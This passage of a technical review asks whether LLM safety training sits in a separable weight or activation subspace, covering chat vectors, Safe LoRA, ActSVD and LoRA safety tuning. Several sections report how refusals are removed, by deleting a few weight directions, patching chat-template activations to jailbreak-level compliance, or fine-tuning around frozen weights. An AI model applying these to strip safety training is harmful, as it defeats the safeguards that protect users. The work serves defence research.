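Choosing a layer is harder for a contrast than for the null-space projectors, which are built separately for each matrix they protect. Abu Shairah and colleagues test candidate layers on held-out prompts and choose the direction that causes the most refusals of harmful prompts while keeping the KL divergence of the model's predictions on harmless ones to at most 0.1. Zhu and colleagues look for layers that fine-tuning changes more on harmful inputs than on harmless ones. In the 3B model, the ratio of these changes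 peaked at 2.27 in layer 23, and they first penalised movement in layers 20 to 26. Movement along the refusal direction there fell almost to zero, but safety did not recover because the later layers still moved as much as before. They had to extend the penalty to layers 19 to 32. A subspace can therefore fail because it covers too few layers, even if its directions are right.

Harm types that are missing from the sample are a problem for every construction. In the three-coordinate example, a difference in means computed only from violent requests gives the direction (0, 1, 0) and leaves the fraud signal unprotected. Hossain and colleagues report what may be a real case. WildGuard's ASR on physical-harm prompts was 0% before and after ordinary fine-tuning but 10% with their penalty, which they attribute to having few such prompts among their 38 harmful examples. Rates in that category come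 in steps of ten points, so the regression is probably a single response. Their remedy, sampling prompts from every harm category, is sensible for a contrast, but with a null-space projector each new kind of harmful prompt adds directions that the adapter can no longer read.

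## Does the weight difference mix safety with instruction following and chat formatting?

Unlike the gradient and activation constructions, the weight difference V uses no harmful prompts, so it doesn't separate safety from everything else the developer trained. Experiments show that adding V to other models transfers instruction following as well as refusals. The evidence on chat formatting is less direct, because the most careful measurements come from activations.

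### What goes into V

Developers usually train a base model first on example conversations (instruction tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference training). Safety examples may form a stage of their own or sit inside the other two, and most of the training text arrives in the chat template. If safety training came last and the developer had saved the weights after every stage, V would be the sum

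V = (W_instruction − W_base) + (W_preference − W_instruction) + (W_aligned − W_preference),

and only the last bracket would belong in a safety subspace. Developers seldom release the intermediate checkpoints, and if the safety examples sit inside another stage, no checkpoint separates them.

An SVD of V doesn't separate them either, because it ranks directions by size. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the developer of Qwen2.5-7B continued pretraining it on code, the weight change was 70 times as large as the post-training differences in the paper's main experiments. Subtracting the general base model from a chat model specialised in code would include both changes in V. At that ratio, if the two changes are perpendicular, post-training accounts for only about 1/4,900 of V's squared size,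 and safety for some fraction of that.

The first-order approximation behind the gradient methods shows the same problem. Adding V to the base weights changes the log-probability of a response y by about ⟨V, ∇log p(y)⟩, with the gradient taken at the base weights. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses this relation to turn V into training text. V is the same whether y is a refusal or a bread recipe. Only the gradient differs, and an SVD of V doesn't use the gradient.

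Some of the changes in V may reduce safety. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compares 32 models, concludes that post-training and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) may systematically degrade safety.

### Adding V to another model

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration of the mixture in *Chat Vector*. They wanted a Chinese chat model without the expense of preference training in Chinese. They continued pretraining the Llama-2-13B base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added V, which they computed from the original English base and chat checkpoints. For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 prompt-response pairs, with and without adding V afterwards.

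GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 translated questions on a 10-point scale, counting its own answers as 10. For safety, GPT-3.5 judged the responses to 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories.

| Chinese Llama-2-13B with | Answer quality | Unsafe responses, insults | Unsafe responses, crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| V only | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Fine-tuning and V | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

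V also seemed to carry the ability to hold a conversation. The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges, yet in one example the model with V recalled a phrase the user had earlier asked it to remember. A version that started from the chat model, without V added afterwards, did not recall it. This is a single case, and Huang and colleagues used no human graders for any of the results.

They also found that V carried a tendency to reply in English. When they added V to another Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of its responses to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and many of the rest were in English. Halving V raised the share of Chinese responses to 99.9%, but answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61, and unsafe responses to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Scaling V down therefore weakened English replies, instruction following and safety together. Halving V did almost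 no harm when the Chinese model had already been fine-tuned, presumably because fine-tuning had supplied the same abilities.

Later tests confirm that V carries general ability. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing*, added the V of Llama 3 to the base checkpoint of Llama 3.1. At 8 billion parameters, the score on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows checkable instructions, rose from 32.3 to 72.3, compared with 71.5 for Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model. Scores on a test of tool use rose from 24.8 to 51.9, compared with 82.1 for the chat model. None of these tests measured refusals.

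Cao and colleagues also found that Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which shared post-training data, had similar weight differences. But the V of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was almost perpendicular to the V of a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained from the same base. The directions in V therefore depend on how the developer trained the model, and a subspace from one chat model may not work for another from the same base.

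Qin and colleagues extended the arithmetic to diffusion language models in October 2026. These models fill in masked text over many passes instead of writing from left to right. Adding the V of Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B, a diffusion model descended from the same base, raised its IFEval score from 49.7 to 59.2. For a pair built on Ministral 3, a 3-billion-parameter model, adding V raised the score from 23.2 to 60.6.

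The 8-billion-parameter version of that second pair gave the most direct evidence on formatting. On the same 20 prompts, the combined model scored 60.8 with the chat template of the model that supplied V, and one answer looped. With the diffusion model's own template it scored 17.9, and 12 answers looped. V evidently carried over the ability to use its source model's template. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because Qin and colleagues had frozen the embeddings of the diffusion template's turn markers at zero, so the model got no information from them.

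### Formatting in the activations

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, examined what formatting does to the comparison between an aligned model and its base. Researchers often run the aligned model in its chat template and the base model on plain text, then subtract one set of activations from the other. Nakamura ran both checkpoints in both formats and formed four matrices, with one column per harmful prompt:

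- **Naive:** the aligned model in the template minus the base model on plain text.
- **Template-matched:** the aligned model minus the base model, both in the template.
- **Within-aligned:** the aligned model in the template minus the same model on plain text.
- **Difference-in-differences:** the template-matched matrix minus its average column on harmless prompts.

Nakamura ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and took the activations at the last prompt token. Nakamura then computed each matrix's effective rank, the number of singular directions needed to hold 95% of its squared size, and the cosine between its top singular direction and the refusal direction.

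The ranks below are averages over layers, converted from Nakamura's figures, which are fractions of the activation's dimension.

| Model | Rank: naive | Rank: matched | Rank: controls subtracted | Cosine: naive | Cosine: matched | Cosine: controls subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 46 | 12 | 41 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Gemma | 34 | 17 | 43 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Qwen | 34 | 16 | 59 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

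Only subtracting the harmless controls recovered the refusal direction. Matching the template cut the apparent rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9 but did almost nothing to recover that direction.

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the aligned model's activations average (5, 1) on harmful prompts and (5, −1) on harmless ones. Suppose the base model averages (3, 0) on both in the template and (1, 0) on both as plain text. The naive difference on harmful prompts uses the plain-text average and is (4, 1), which has a cosine of 0.24 with the refusal axis (0, 1). Matching the template gives (2, 1), with a cosine of 0.45. The matched difference on harmless prompts is (2, −1), so post-training shifted the first coordinate by 2 on both kinds of prompt. Subtracting the harmless difference from the harmful one removes this shift and leaves (0, 2), which lies on the refusal axis.

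The rank after matching is misleadingly low because a large shift common to all prompts accounts for most of the matrix's size. Removing the shift raises the rank to 41 on Llama, close to the naive figure, and to well above the naive figure on Gemma and Qwen. Low rank isn't specific to safety either, since differences between English and French prompts, or between questions and statements, also needed only about 1% of the available directions.

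Part of the rise in cosine similarity is expected by construction, because the average column of the last matrix equals the aligned model's refusal direction minus the base model's own difference in means. The four matrices omit an obvious variant, the naive difference with controls subtracted. Formatting that affects all prompts equally would also cancel in that variant, so matching the template may be unnecessary for finding the direction.

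Matching also has a drawback, because a base model may be unable to handle a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of a small Qwen 3 model produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. Some of the matched difference may therefore reflect the base model's failure to handle the template.

Nakamura then removed the top three directions of the matched matrix from the aligned models' middle layers. Refusal of harmful prompts fell from 99% to 0% on Gemma and from 96% to 54% on Qwen, but only from 97% to 80% on Llama. Removing three random directions had little effect. On Llama, removing the strongest direction alone lowered refusal to 84%, while removing the second strongest left it at 99%. Ranking the directions by singular value therefore did not rank them by importance for refusal. Methods that keep the top directions of V also rely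 on a ranking by singular value, but they apply it to weights.

### From activations back to weights

Nakamura's study measures activations and explicitly leaves LoRA fine-tuning out of its scope, so its bearing on V is an inference. For one weight matrix, let x_a be the input in the aligned model and x_b the input in the base model. The change in output is

W_aligned x_a − W_base x_b = V x_a + W_base (x_a − x_b).

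In the naive comparison, the two models read different text, so the second term includes formatting effects unrelated to V. This mismatch inflated the rank by 2.0 to 3.9 times, but it cannot affect a subspace built from weights, because computing V requires no text. The inflation is therefore not evidence against Safe LoRA.

The shift that remains after matching is relevant to V. Given the same tokens, the two checkpoints' activations can differ only because weights changed in this layer or an earlier one. The shift is common to harmful and harmless prompts and large enough to dominate the top singular direction. So the weight differences, taken together across layers, must contain a large change that does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

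This doesn't show which matrices contain the change, or whether it dominates the SVD of any one of them. Activations are a poor guide to weight directions. When Qin and colleagues trained a standard model and its diffusion descendant on the same data, the cosine similarity between the two weight updates was only 0.009 for math and 0.016 for code. But adding either update to the diffusion model changed its activations in much more similar directions. A more direct test would multiply each V by its layer's inputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and check whether V's top output directions respond differently to the two.

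The weight-space counterpart to subtracting harmless controls is choosing a better reference model. *Reasoning Vectors* (2025) subtracts two models that share their pretraining and training data, so that their common features cancel and mainly reasoning ability remains. For safety, the pair would be two models with the same instruction tuning, only one of which had safety training. Chat models rarely come with a matching model that lacks safety training. RESTA, a 2024 method for restoring lost refusals, makes one by damaging the aligned model's safety, on the grounds that V also encodes helpfulness.

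### When refusal depends on the template

Removing everything related to formatting could also remove part of the safety mechanism. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the template tokens between the user's request and the answer. They studied six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and found that many attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, shifted their attention from the request to these template tokens when the request was harmful.

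To test whether this mattered, they paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length. They replaced the values that attention heads read from one region of the harmful prompt with those from the harmless prompt. Replacing the template values in a few heads moved the models strongly towards complying. Replacing the request values had much less effect in most models, even across many heads. When they kept replacing the template values while the models wrote their answers, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under established jailbreaks.

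The experiment shows that the model forms its judgement at the template tokens, but not that the judgement is about formatting. These tokens come after the request, so they already contain information about it. This also explains why replacing the request at that point had so little effect.

Later work also suggests that safety behaviour depends on the chat template. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the template tokens that introduce the assistant's turn and inserts them again partway through an answer. The activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless content in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, and the separation becomes clearer later in the answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) notes that aligned and unaligned models differ mostly in the first few tokens of the answer, which come directly after the template.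 Other trained behaviour depends on the template too. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 and Mistral chat models held to their answers more firmly in the chat template than in plain text.

These findings are compatible with Nakamura's. The last prompt token is a template token, and the refusal direction appears there once the harmless controls are removed. The signal is the difference between harmful and harmless prompts at the template tokens. Subtracting an average shift keeps that difference, but deleting a layer's whole response to template tokens would destroy it.

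Even subtracting the average over controls can remove a signal that refusal needs. Suppose a unit in the model computes max(0, harm + template − 1), where "harm" is 1 for a harmful request and "template" is 1 when the template is present. It outputs 1 for a harmful request in the template and 0 otherwise. An adapter that lowers the template signal from 1 to 0.4 also lowers the refusal output to 0.4, even though the harm signal is unchanged. The template signal is the same for harmful and harmless prompts, so subtracting controls removes it from the safety subspace, and projecting the adapter outside that subspace no longer protects it. Chat fine-tuning data usually contain the same template tokens, so training can easily change that signal.

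Leong and colleagues suggest that this dependence is avoidable. A probe trained on template positions could also recognise harmful text in the model's answers. They tested a defence against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request. Adding the harmfulness direction whenever the probe fired cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B.

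### What the mixture costs

Suppose a layer's V has two output directions, chat ability with singular value 0.9 and refusal with singular value 0.3. Chat ability accounts for 90% of V's squared size. A user's fine-tuning shifts the output by 2 along the chat direction, which is useful task learning, and by −1 along the refusal direction, which damages refusal.

| Subspace | Inside projection leaves | Outside projection leaves |
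|---|---|---|
| Both directions | (2, −1): filters nothing | (0, 0): blocks everything |
| Chat direction only | (2, 0): task learned, refusal intact | (0, −1): task lost, refusal damaged |
| Refusal direction only | (0, −1): task lost, refusal damaged | (2, 0): task learned, refusal intact |

As in the earlier toy layer, if the subspace is too wide, inside projection filters nothing and outside projection blocks everything. Choosing directions by size doesn't help here, because keeping only the strongest gives the chat direction, and a rule that keeps 95% of V's squared size, like the one in *CSULoRA*, gives both the chat and safety directions.

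Judging by the table, Safe LoRA may work because inside projection benefits from the mixture, which runs against the method's rationale. The σ²/‖V‖_F scaling in its fast version turns (2, −1) into about (1.71, −0.09). This keeps most of the task learning and removes most of the damage, because refusal is the smaller part of V. If refusal had the larger singular value, the result would be (0.19, −0.85), and Safe LoRA would keep most of the damage and discard most of the task learning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

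The mixture is a drawback for outside projection, and some of it may be unavoidable. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) restored 90% of safety performance by intervening on about 5% of a model's neurons. The neurons most important for safety and for helpfulness overlapped heavily, although the two needed different activation patterns. A subspace that protects the shared neurons will also restrict updates that make the model more helpful.

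Users would notice this drawback most when changing something that post-training added. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, V pushed a Chinese model towards answering in English. Fine-tuning the English chat model to reply in Chinese has to counteract that part of V, and an outside projection built from all of V's strong directions would hinder this, although replying in Chinese has nothing to do with refusing harmful requests.

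## Does any of these constructions isolate safety from general ability?

None of the three constructions has yet produced a subspace that contains only safety. Ponkshe and colleagues, who ran the most direct tests, found that the strongest directions in the weight difference V, in fine-tuning updates and in activations all serve ordinary tasks too. In other experiments, researchers have removed or added refusals with little effect on a model's general ability, which suggests that part of safety lies in weaker directions. Both findings can be true, because we can infer little about the weak directions from overlap among the strongest ones.

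### Projecting useful and harmful updates

Ponkshe and colleagues studied base and aligned versions of five models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They built one candidate subspace from V. For the other, they fine-tuned base models on question-answer pairs from the BeaverTails dataset whose answers were labelled safe, then subtracted the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. This difference should reflect safety training without the instruction training that V also contains.

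In both cases the subspace is the span of the top k left singular vectors, U_k, as in *LoX*. They varied k from 1% to 99% of the available directions and added two controls of the same size: k of V's singular directions picked at random, and the top k directions of a random matrix. To measure how much of an update ΔW lies in a subspace, they used the energy-kept ratio:

E_k(ΔW) = ‖U_kU_kᵀΔW‖_F² / ‖ΔW‖_F².

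The toy adapter from the first section has a ratio of 0.8, since 80% of its squared length is inside the subspace. An update unrelated to the subspace has a ratio of about k/d, where d is the number of output directions.

They first fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, training all the weights rather than an adapter. They then applied inside projection to both updates and measured GSM8K accuracy for the math update and a judge model's harmfulness score (1 to 5) for the harmful one.

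The energy-kept ratio grew in proportion to k for V's top directions and for both controls, with math and harmful updates alike, so neither kind of update concentrates in V's strongest directions. But those directions affected behaviour more than random ones holding the same energy. The table, calculated from the scores that Ponkshe and colleagues report, shows how much of the fine-tuning effect remained when inside projection kept a quarter of the directions.

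| Model | Math gain kept, V's strongest directions | Math gain kept, random directions of V | Rise in harmfulness kept, V's strongest directions | Rise in harmfulness kept, random directions of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

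Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that V's strongest directions are simply those where any change has a large effect, and that they amplify useful and harmful training equally. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Averaged over the five models, choosing V's strongest directions instead of random ones increased the retained math gain by 10 percentage points and the retained harmfulness by 21. With half of the directions, the differences were 14 and 22 points. The math figures are coarse, since Qwen2.5-7B gained only seven points of accuracy from fine-tuning. Even so, harmful updates seem to rely on V's strongest directions somewhat more than math updates do, which fits the *LoX* hypothesis that fine-tuning does its damage along those directions.

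The safety-only subspace is a weaker control than its name suggests, because it comes from the weight changes of models that had learned little safety. Safety tuning lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat model scored 1.74. Llama-3.2-1B went from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the official aligned version. The training answers may be part of the problem, because an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the weight experiments on Llama-3.2-1B after safety tuning with DPO and found the same pattern.

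### Removing harm from a mixed dataset

Their next experiment is closer to what a defence has to do. They replaced 20% of the math data with harmful examples, fine-tuned on the mixture, and applied outside projection to see whether it would remove the harm and keep the math. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together as the projection removed more directions. Removing V's strongest directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-1.5B, for ten different layers, did not separate harmfulness from accuracy any more cleanly.

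The tables for this experiment seem to report inside projection instead. They are captioned that way, and both scores rise with the size of the subspace, whereas outside projection removes more of the update as the subspace grows, which should lower them. That leaves the paper's plots as the evidence for the outside-projection result. In the tables, Llama-2-7B's harmfulness scores for V's strongest directions and for a random matrix match to two decimal places at all five subspace sizes. This is closer than we would expect even from two equivalent methods, so one set may have been copied by mistake.

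Still, the results suggest that tests of projection defences need a random control. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. Keeping a random half of V's singular directions retained 60% of the accuracy gain but only 26% of the rise in harmfulness. A projection defence may therefore beat plain fine-tuning because it makes the update smaller, rather than because its subspace is well chosen.

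MMLU accuracy stayed at about 61–62% in the 1.5B Qwen model and about 64–65% in the 3B model under every projection, so the drop in harmfulness did not come from a general loss of ability. The models also refused only 3% to 6% of harmless prompts, which suggests that the drop did not come from indiscriminate refusal either.

### Comparing the updates with each other

Perhaps a safety subspace exists somewhere other than in V's top directions. To look for it, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates directly. For each update, they took the smallest number of top output directions that accounts for a fraction η of its squared size. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the directions for two updates, k₁ and k₂ of them, the mode subspace overlap is

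MSO = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖_F² / min(k₁, k₂).

This is the same 0-to-1 score that the one-shot study computed for gradients, except that here η determines how many directions count.

Safety training and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on safety, so Ponkshe and colleagues expected their updates to share directions if a safety subspace existed. All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. But the math and harmful updates overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates were not the most overlapping pair in any layer of any model. For the safety-tuned models, the math update overlapped with the safety update more than the harmful update did.

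Part of this result follows from how the updates were made. The math and harmful runs started from the same weights and used the same training settings, so both probably contain changes unrelated to their subject. The alignment run started from a different checkpoint and used far more varied data. The overlap measure, like projection, also ignores sign, so the negated alignment update, −V, which the paper describes as harmful, has the same overlap as V.

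More importantly, the measure can miss a shared direction that carries little energy. Suppose three updates have these singular values along four perpendicular output directions:

| Update | General direction | Safety direction | Math direction | Chat direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Math training | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With η = 0.95, each update keeps only its largest direction. The harmful and math updates then have an overlap of 1, and the harmful and alignment updates have an overlap of 0, even though only the latter pair shares a safety direction. Raising η to 1 includes the safety direction, and both overlaps become 0.5. Raising η does not work in a real model, because the updates have nearly full rank and almost everything overlaps at high η. The experiment therefore shows that safety does not dominate these updates,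 but it leaves open whether a weaker safety direction exists.

### Activations that overlap and can still be told apart

In the last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. They ran 5,000 math prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the aligned model, the math-trained model and the model trained on the mixture. One harmful set came from BeaverTails and the other from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, some of them toxic. The researchers stacked the last-token activations at each layer into matrices and computed the overlaps. Harmful and math activations overlapped more than expected by chance, sometimes more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other.

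They do not describe centring the activations, which means subtracting an average activation before the singular value decomposition. Raw activations usually have a large component common to all prompts, which then dominates the top directions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, harmful prompts average (5, 1) and harmless ones (5, −1). The cosine between their top directions is 24/26, so their overlap is 0.85, even though the sign of the second coordinate separates the two groups perfectly.

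Centring the activations would not fix the test. If we subtract the shared average (5, 0), the groups become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which lie on one line, so the overlap rises to 1. If we subtract each group's own average, the difference between them disappears. The overlap measure compares the axes along which activations vary, whereas a classifier uses each group's position on an axis. Two groups can therefore occupy the same subspace and still be easy to separate with a linear classifier.

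Classifiers can separate harmful from harmless instructions using a model's activations, as SaLoRA's probes did. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on each attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and more than half of the probes made this distinction with over 95% accuracy. The separating direction can be weak relative to the rest of the activations, which is why Hossain and colleagues amplified it.

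However, separable activations do not prove that safety occupies a separate part of the model. When Wei and colleagues removed the heads with the most accurate probes, the model lost more general ability for a given loss of safety than when they removed weights selected by the method described below. Many heads can evidently encode that a request is harmful without producing the refusal.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find a direction in a given model that controls refusal. They dispute the stronger assumption, behind defences such as Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, that one low-dimensional subspace is specific to safety and remains valid as the weights change. They repeated their activation test with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset in place of the math prompts and got the same result. None of their experiments projected an adapter away from a difference in means, so they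 didn't test the contrast construction as a defence would use it.

### Subtracting general ability

The best evidence that safety can be separated from general ability comes from ActSVD, which starts by assuming the two are mixed. Wei and colleagues developed it to find which directions in a weight matrix W matter for a given behaviour. They collect W's inputs X while the model writes a set of responses, using only the response tokens, and, as in SaLoRA, take the leading left singular vectors U of WX. UUᵀW is then the best low-rank substitute for W on those responses.

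ActSVD needs two sets of responses. One consists of Llama-2-chat's refusals of harmful instructions from AdvBench, and the other consists of general instructions and answers, with the safety-related ones filtered out. If Πˢ and Πᵘ project onto the top output directions for safety and for general ability (utility), the part to remove is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW.

Suppose the top safety direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the top utility direction is (1, 0). The product keeps only the component (0, 0.6) of the safety direction. The other 64% of that direction's squared length lies along the utility direction, so the method leaves it in the model. ActSVD therefore isolates the part of safety that lies outside the protected utility directions, which may not be all of it.

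The subtraction made a large difference in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Deleting only the strongest safety direction from each matrix, without sparing utility, cut average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 58% to 38%. When Wei and colleagues removed the top six safety directions but protected the top 96 utility directions, accuracy stayed at 58%. The attack success rate was 71% under normal use, and over 90% when the attacker added an adversarial suffix or changed how the model sampled words. They found that removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions per matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break safety. They judged refusals by keyword on 100 prompts and tested only two sizes of one model family, which is now old.

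In both this study and Ponkshe and colleagues' study, the strongest directions serve general ability as well as safety. The studies differ on what remains after removing the shared part, because Ponkshe and colleagues never subtracted a utility subspace. Safety and utility directions overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Safe LoRA's experiments adapted only attention matrices, so its subspace came from the part of the model where safety is harder to separate from utility.

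Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks still succeeded even when they isolated the safety-critical weights and kept them frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning can create new pathways that bypass the frozen weights.

A region that carries safety should also stay the same when researchers identify it with different harmful prompts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this on several methods, including two from Wei and colleagues that score individual weights. They identified the region ten times, each time with a different dataset, and divided the number of components common to all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. For most methods and models this share was between 0.28 and 0.72, but in one case, with a method based on LoRA weights, it was 0.01. When they removed the components that also mattered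 for utility, the share fell, in most cases to between 0.14 and 0.37.

They read these numbers as a failure to find a stable safety region, but requiring all ten regions to agree is a strict test. One method gave an overlap of 0.29 for the top 1% of weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so at least 29% of the weights in every region were common to all ten. Ten random selections of 1% would have almost no weights in common. With the utility weights removed, the overlap was still 0.18, so there seems to be a stable core and a larger part that depends on the data. The test did not include ActSVD, and two datasets could pick different weights yet identify nearly the same subspace, so the result is only indirect evidence about projection methods.

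Guo and colleagues used the Fisher matrix to measure the curvature of a refusal loss and a science-question loss in each weight matrix. The top eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for the science questions. In one late layer the shares were 72% and 22%. Safety curvature was therefore more concentrated, but this doesn't show that the two sets of directions differ, because they compared how the eigenvalues were distributed and not how much the eigenvectors overlapped. They also took the measurements on a checkpoint without their safety training, where the many refusals that open in similar words would pull the weights in similar directions.

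The refusal signal survived benign fine-tuning. Decoding the activations at each layer as if the model had to produce its next word there showed that support for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned model, but support for compliant words rose earlier and higher. Science accuracy fell by only about 10%, while refusals collapsed. So fine-tuning can change whether the model refuses while preserving much of its ability and some of its refusal signal.

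### Safety added through LoRA

The boldest claim for separation concerns safety training itself. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained already aligned chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak requests, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. Neither run included general-purpose data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two methods had very different side effects:

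| Version | Success rate on WildJailbreak, a jailbreak test | MMLU accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| All weights | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |

The losses in the last row may not all be lost ability, since Mou and colleagues found that such models often refused harmless instructions.

To explain why LoRA preserved ability, they compared the top eight input directions of the weight change with the top eight of the original matrix. The largest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses.

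A cosine below 0.1 is close to what chance would give. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. The largest of the 64 pairs in one matrix would be about 0.04, and the largest over some 200 matrices about 0.06. Springer and colleagues give the general rule that an update with no particular structure has about d/n of its squared length in a fixed d-dimensional subspace of an n-dimensional space. They argue that this reassuring estimate fails in practice because real training is not random.

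LoRA's initialisation probably explains much of the result. A usually starts with random entries, and its rows determine which input directions the adapter responds to. If training changes A only a little, those directions remain mostly random, whatever the data are about. A full update is instead a sum of gradients built from the layer's actual inputs, and the original matrix is likely to be large along the same input directions.

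Random initialisation alone cannot explain one of Mou and colleagues' results. Adapters trained on 4,000 finance or coding examples overlapped more with the original model than the safety adapter did, and they reduced general performance more. Safety training may need fewer of the model's existing directions than finance or coding does, or refusals may be so easy to learn that the adapter's A matrix moves less. Their activation measurements are stronger evidence for specificity. On benign prompts, LoRA safety training shifted activations less than full training did, but on jailbreak prompts it shifted them more.

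"Orthogonal" here also means orthogonal to only eight directions of the original matrix. A full-rank 4,096 × 4,096 matrix responds to every input direction, so no nonzero update can be orthogonal to all of them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) report a smaller geometric effect in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They trained two reasoning models to refuse harmful requests and found that LoRA kept most of the reasoning ability that full training damaged. They also measured overlap with the original weights on the input and output sides. LoRA's overlap was smaller in most matrices, but often only slightly, and they call this finding preliminary.

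They also tried to enforce the separation by projecting the adapter away from the top 64 left and right singular directions of the original matrix. Safety dropped, so they scaled up the remaining update to compensate. This improved the trade-off on math and science but not consistently on code. The drop in safety means that the safety update lay partly within the model's main directions.

Their mathematical analysis shows when LoRA can add one skill without damaging another. They define the intrinsic dimension of a matrix M as

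‖M‖_F² / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, so a matrix with its size spread evenly over many directions has a high intrinsic dimension. Suppose that the new task needs rank r₀, the adapter has a higher rank r, and a model that knew nothing of the old task would have a loss of C on it. The damage to the old task is then at most about

C(r − r₀) / (intrinsic dimension of the old task).

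An adapter with three ranks to spare would lose at most about 2.5% of C if the old task has intrinsic dimension 118.5, but up to 19% if it has 15.5. The paper suggests that reasoning is a high-dimensional task, like the first case, and that safety is a low-rank addition to it. The proof assumes that the two tasks use perpendicular input subspaces, so it cannot be evidence that safety and ability do. When the paper tested the same approach on a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off. Mou and colleagues had better results with instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

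None of this is likely to transfer to the safety that developers train in at scale. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's 14B model, full fine-tuning on the same refusal data produced weight changes with an intrinsic dimension of about 40 to 100 in most layers, whereas a rank-4 adapter cannot exceed 4. Mou and colleagues also found that the same safety data produced different geometry when they changed only the training method. A subspace obtained this way describes one update, and another update can teach similar refusals through different directions. Chat model developers mix safety with other training and usually update all the weights. Nothing forces the resulting changes into a few directions.

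The OGPSA experiments of Sun and colleagues, which do not depend on LoRA, suggest that safety training does not need the two capability directions that the method protects. The result gives no evidence about the model's other abilities.

### Removing safety and protecting it

The experiments that support separation mostly show that a model can lose or gain refusals while keeping its abilities. A fine-tuning defence has the harder job of preserving refusals while the user's task changes the weights. Removing the six directions per matrix that Wei and colleagues found is enough to remove safety, but that doesn't mean protecting them is enough to preserve it, because safety may also depend on other directions. Their failed attempt to freeze the critical weights is consistent with this.

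Later work has mostly tested related claims rather than repeated the four experiments. Li, Su and colleagues add evidence of entanglement from individual weights and neurons. Guo and colleagues cite the Ponkshe study among works showing that safety occupies a remarkably low-dimensional subspace, but the study concludes nearly the opposite.

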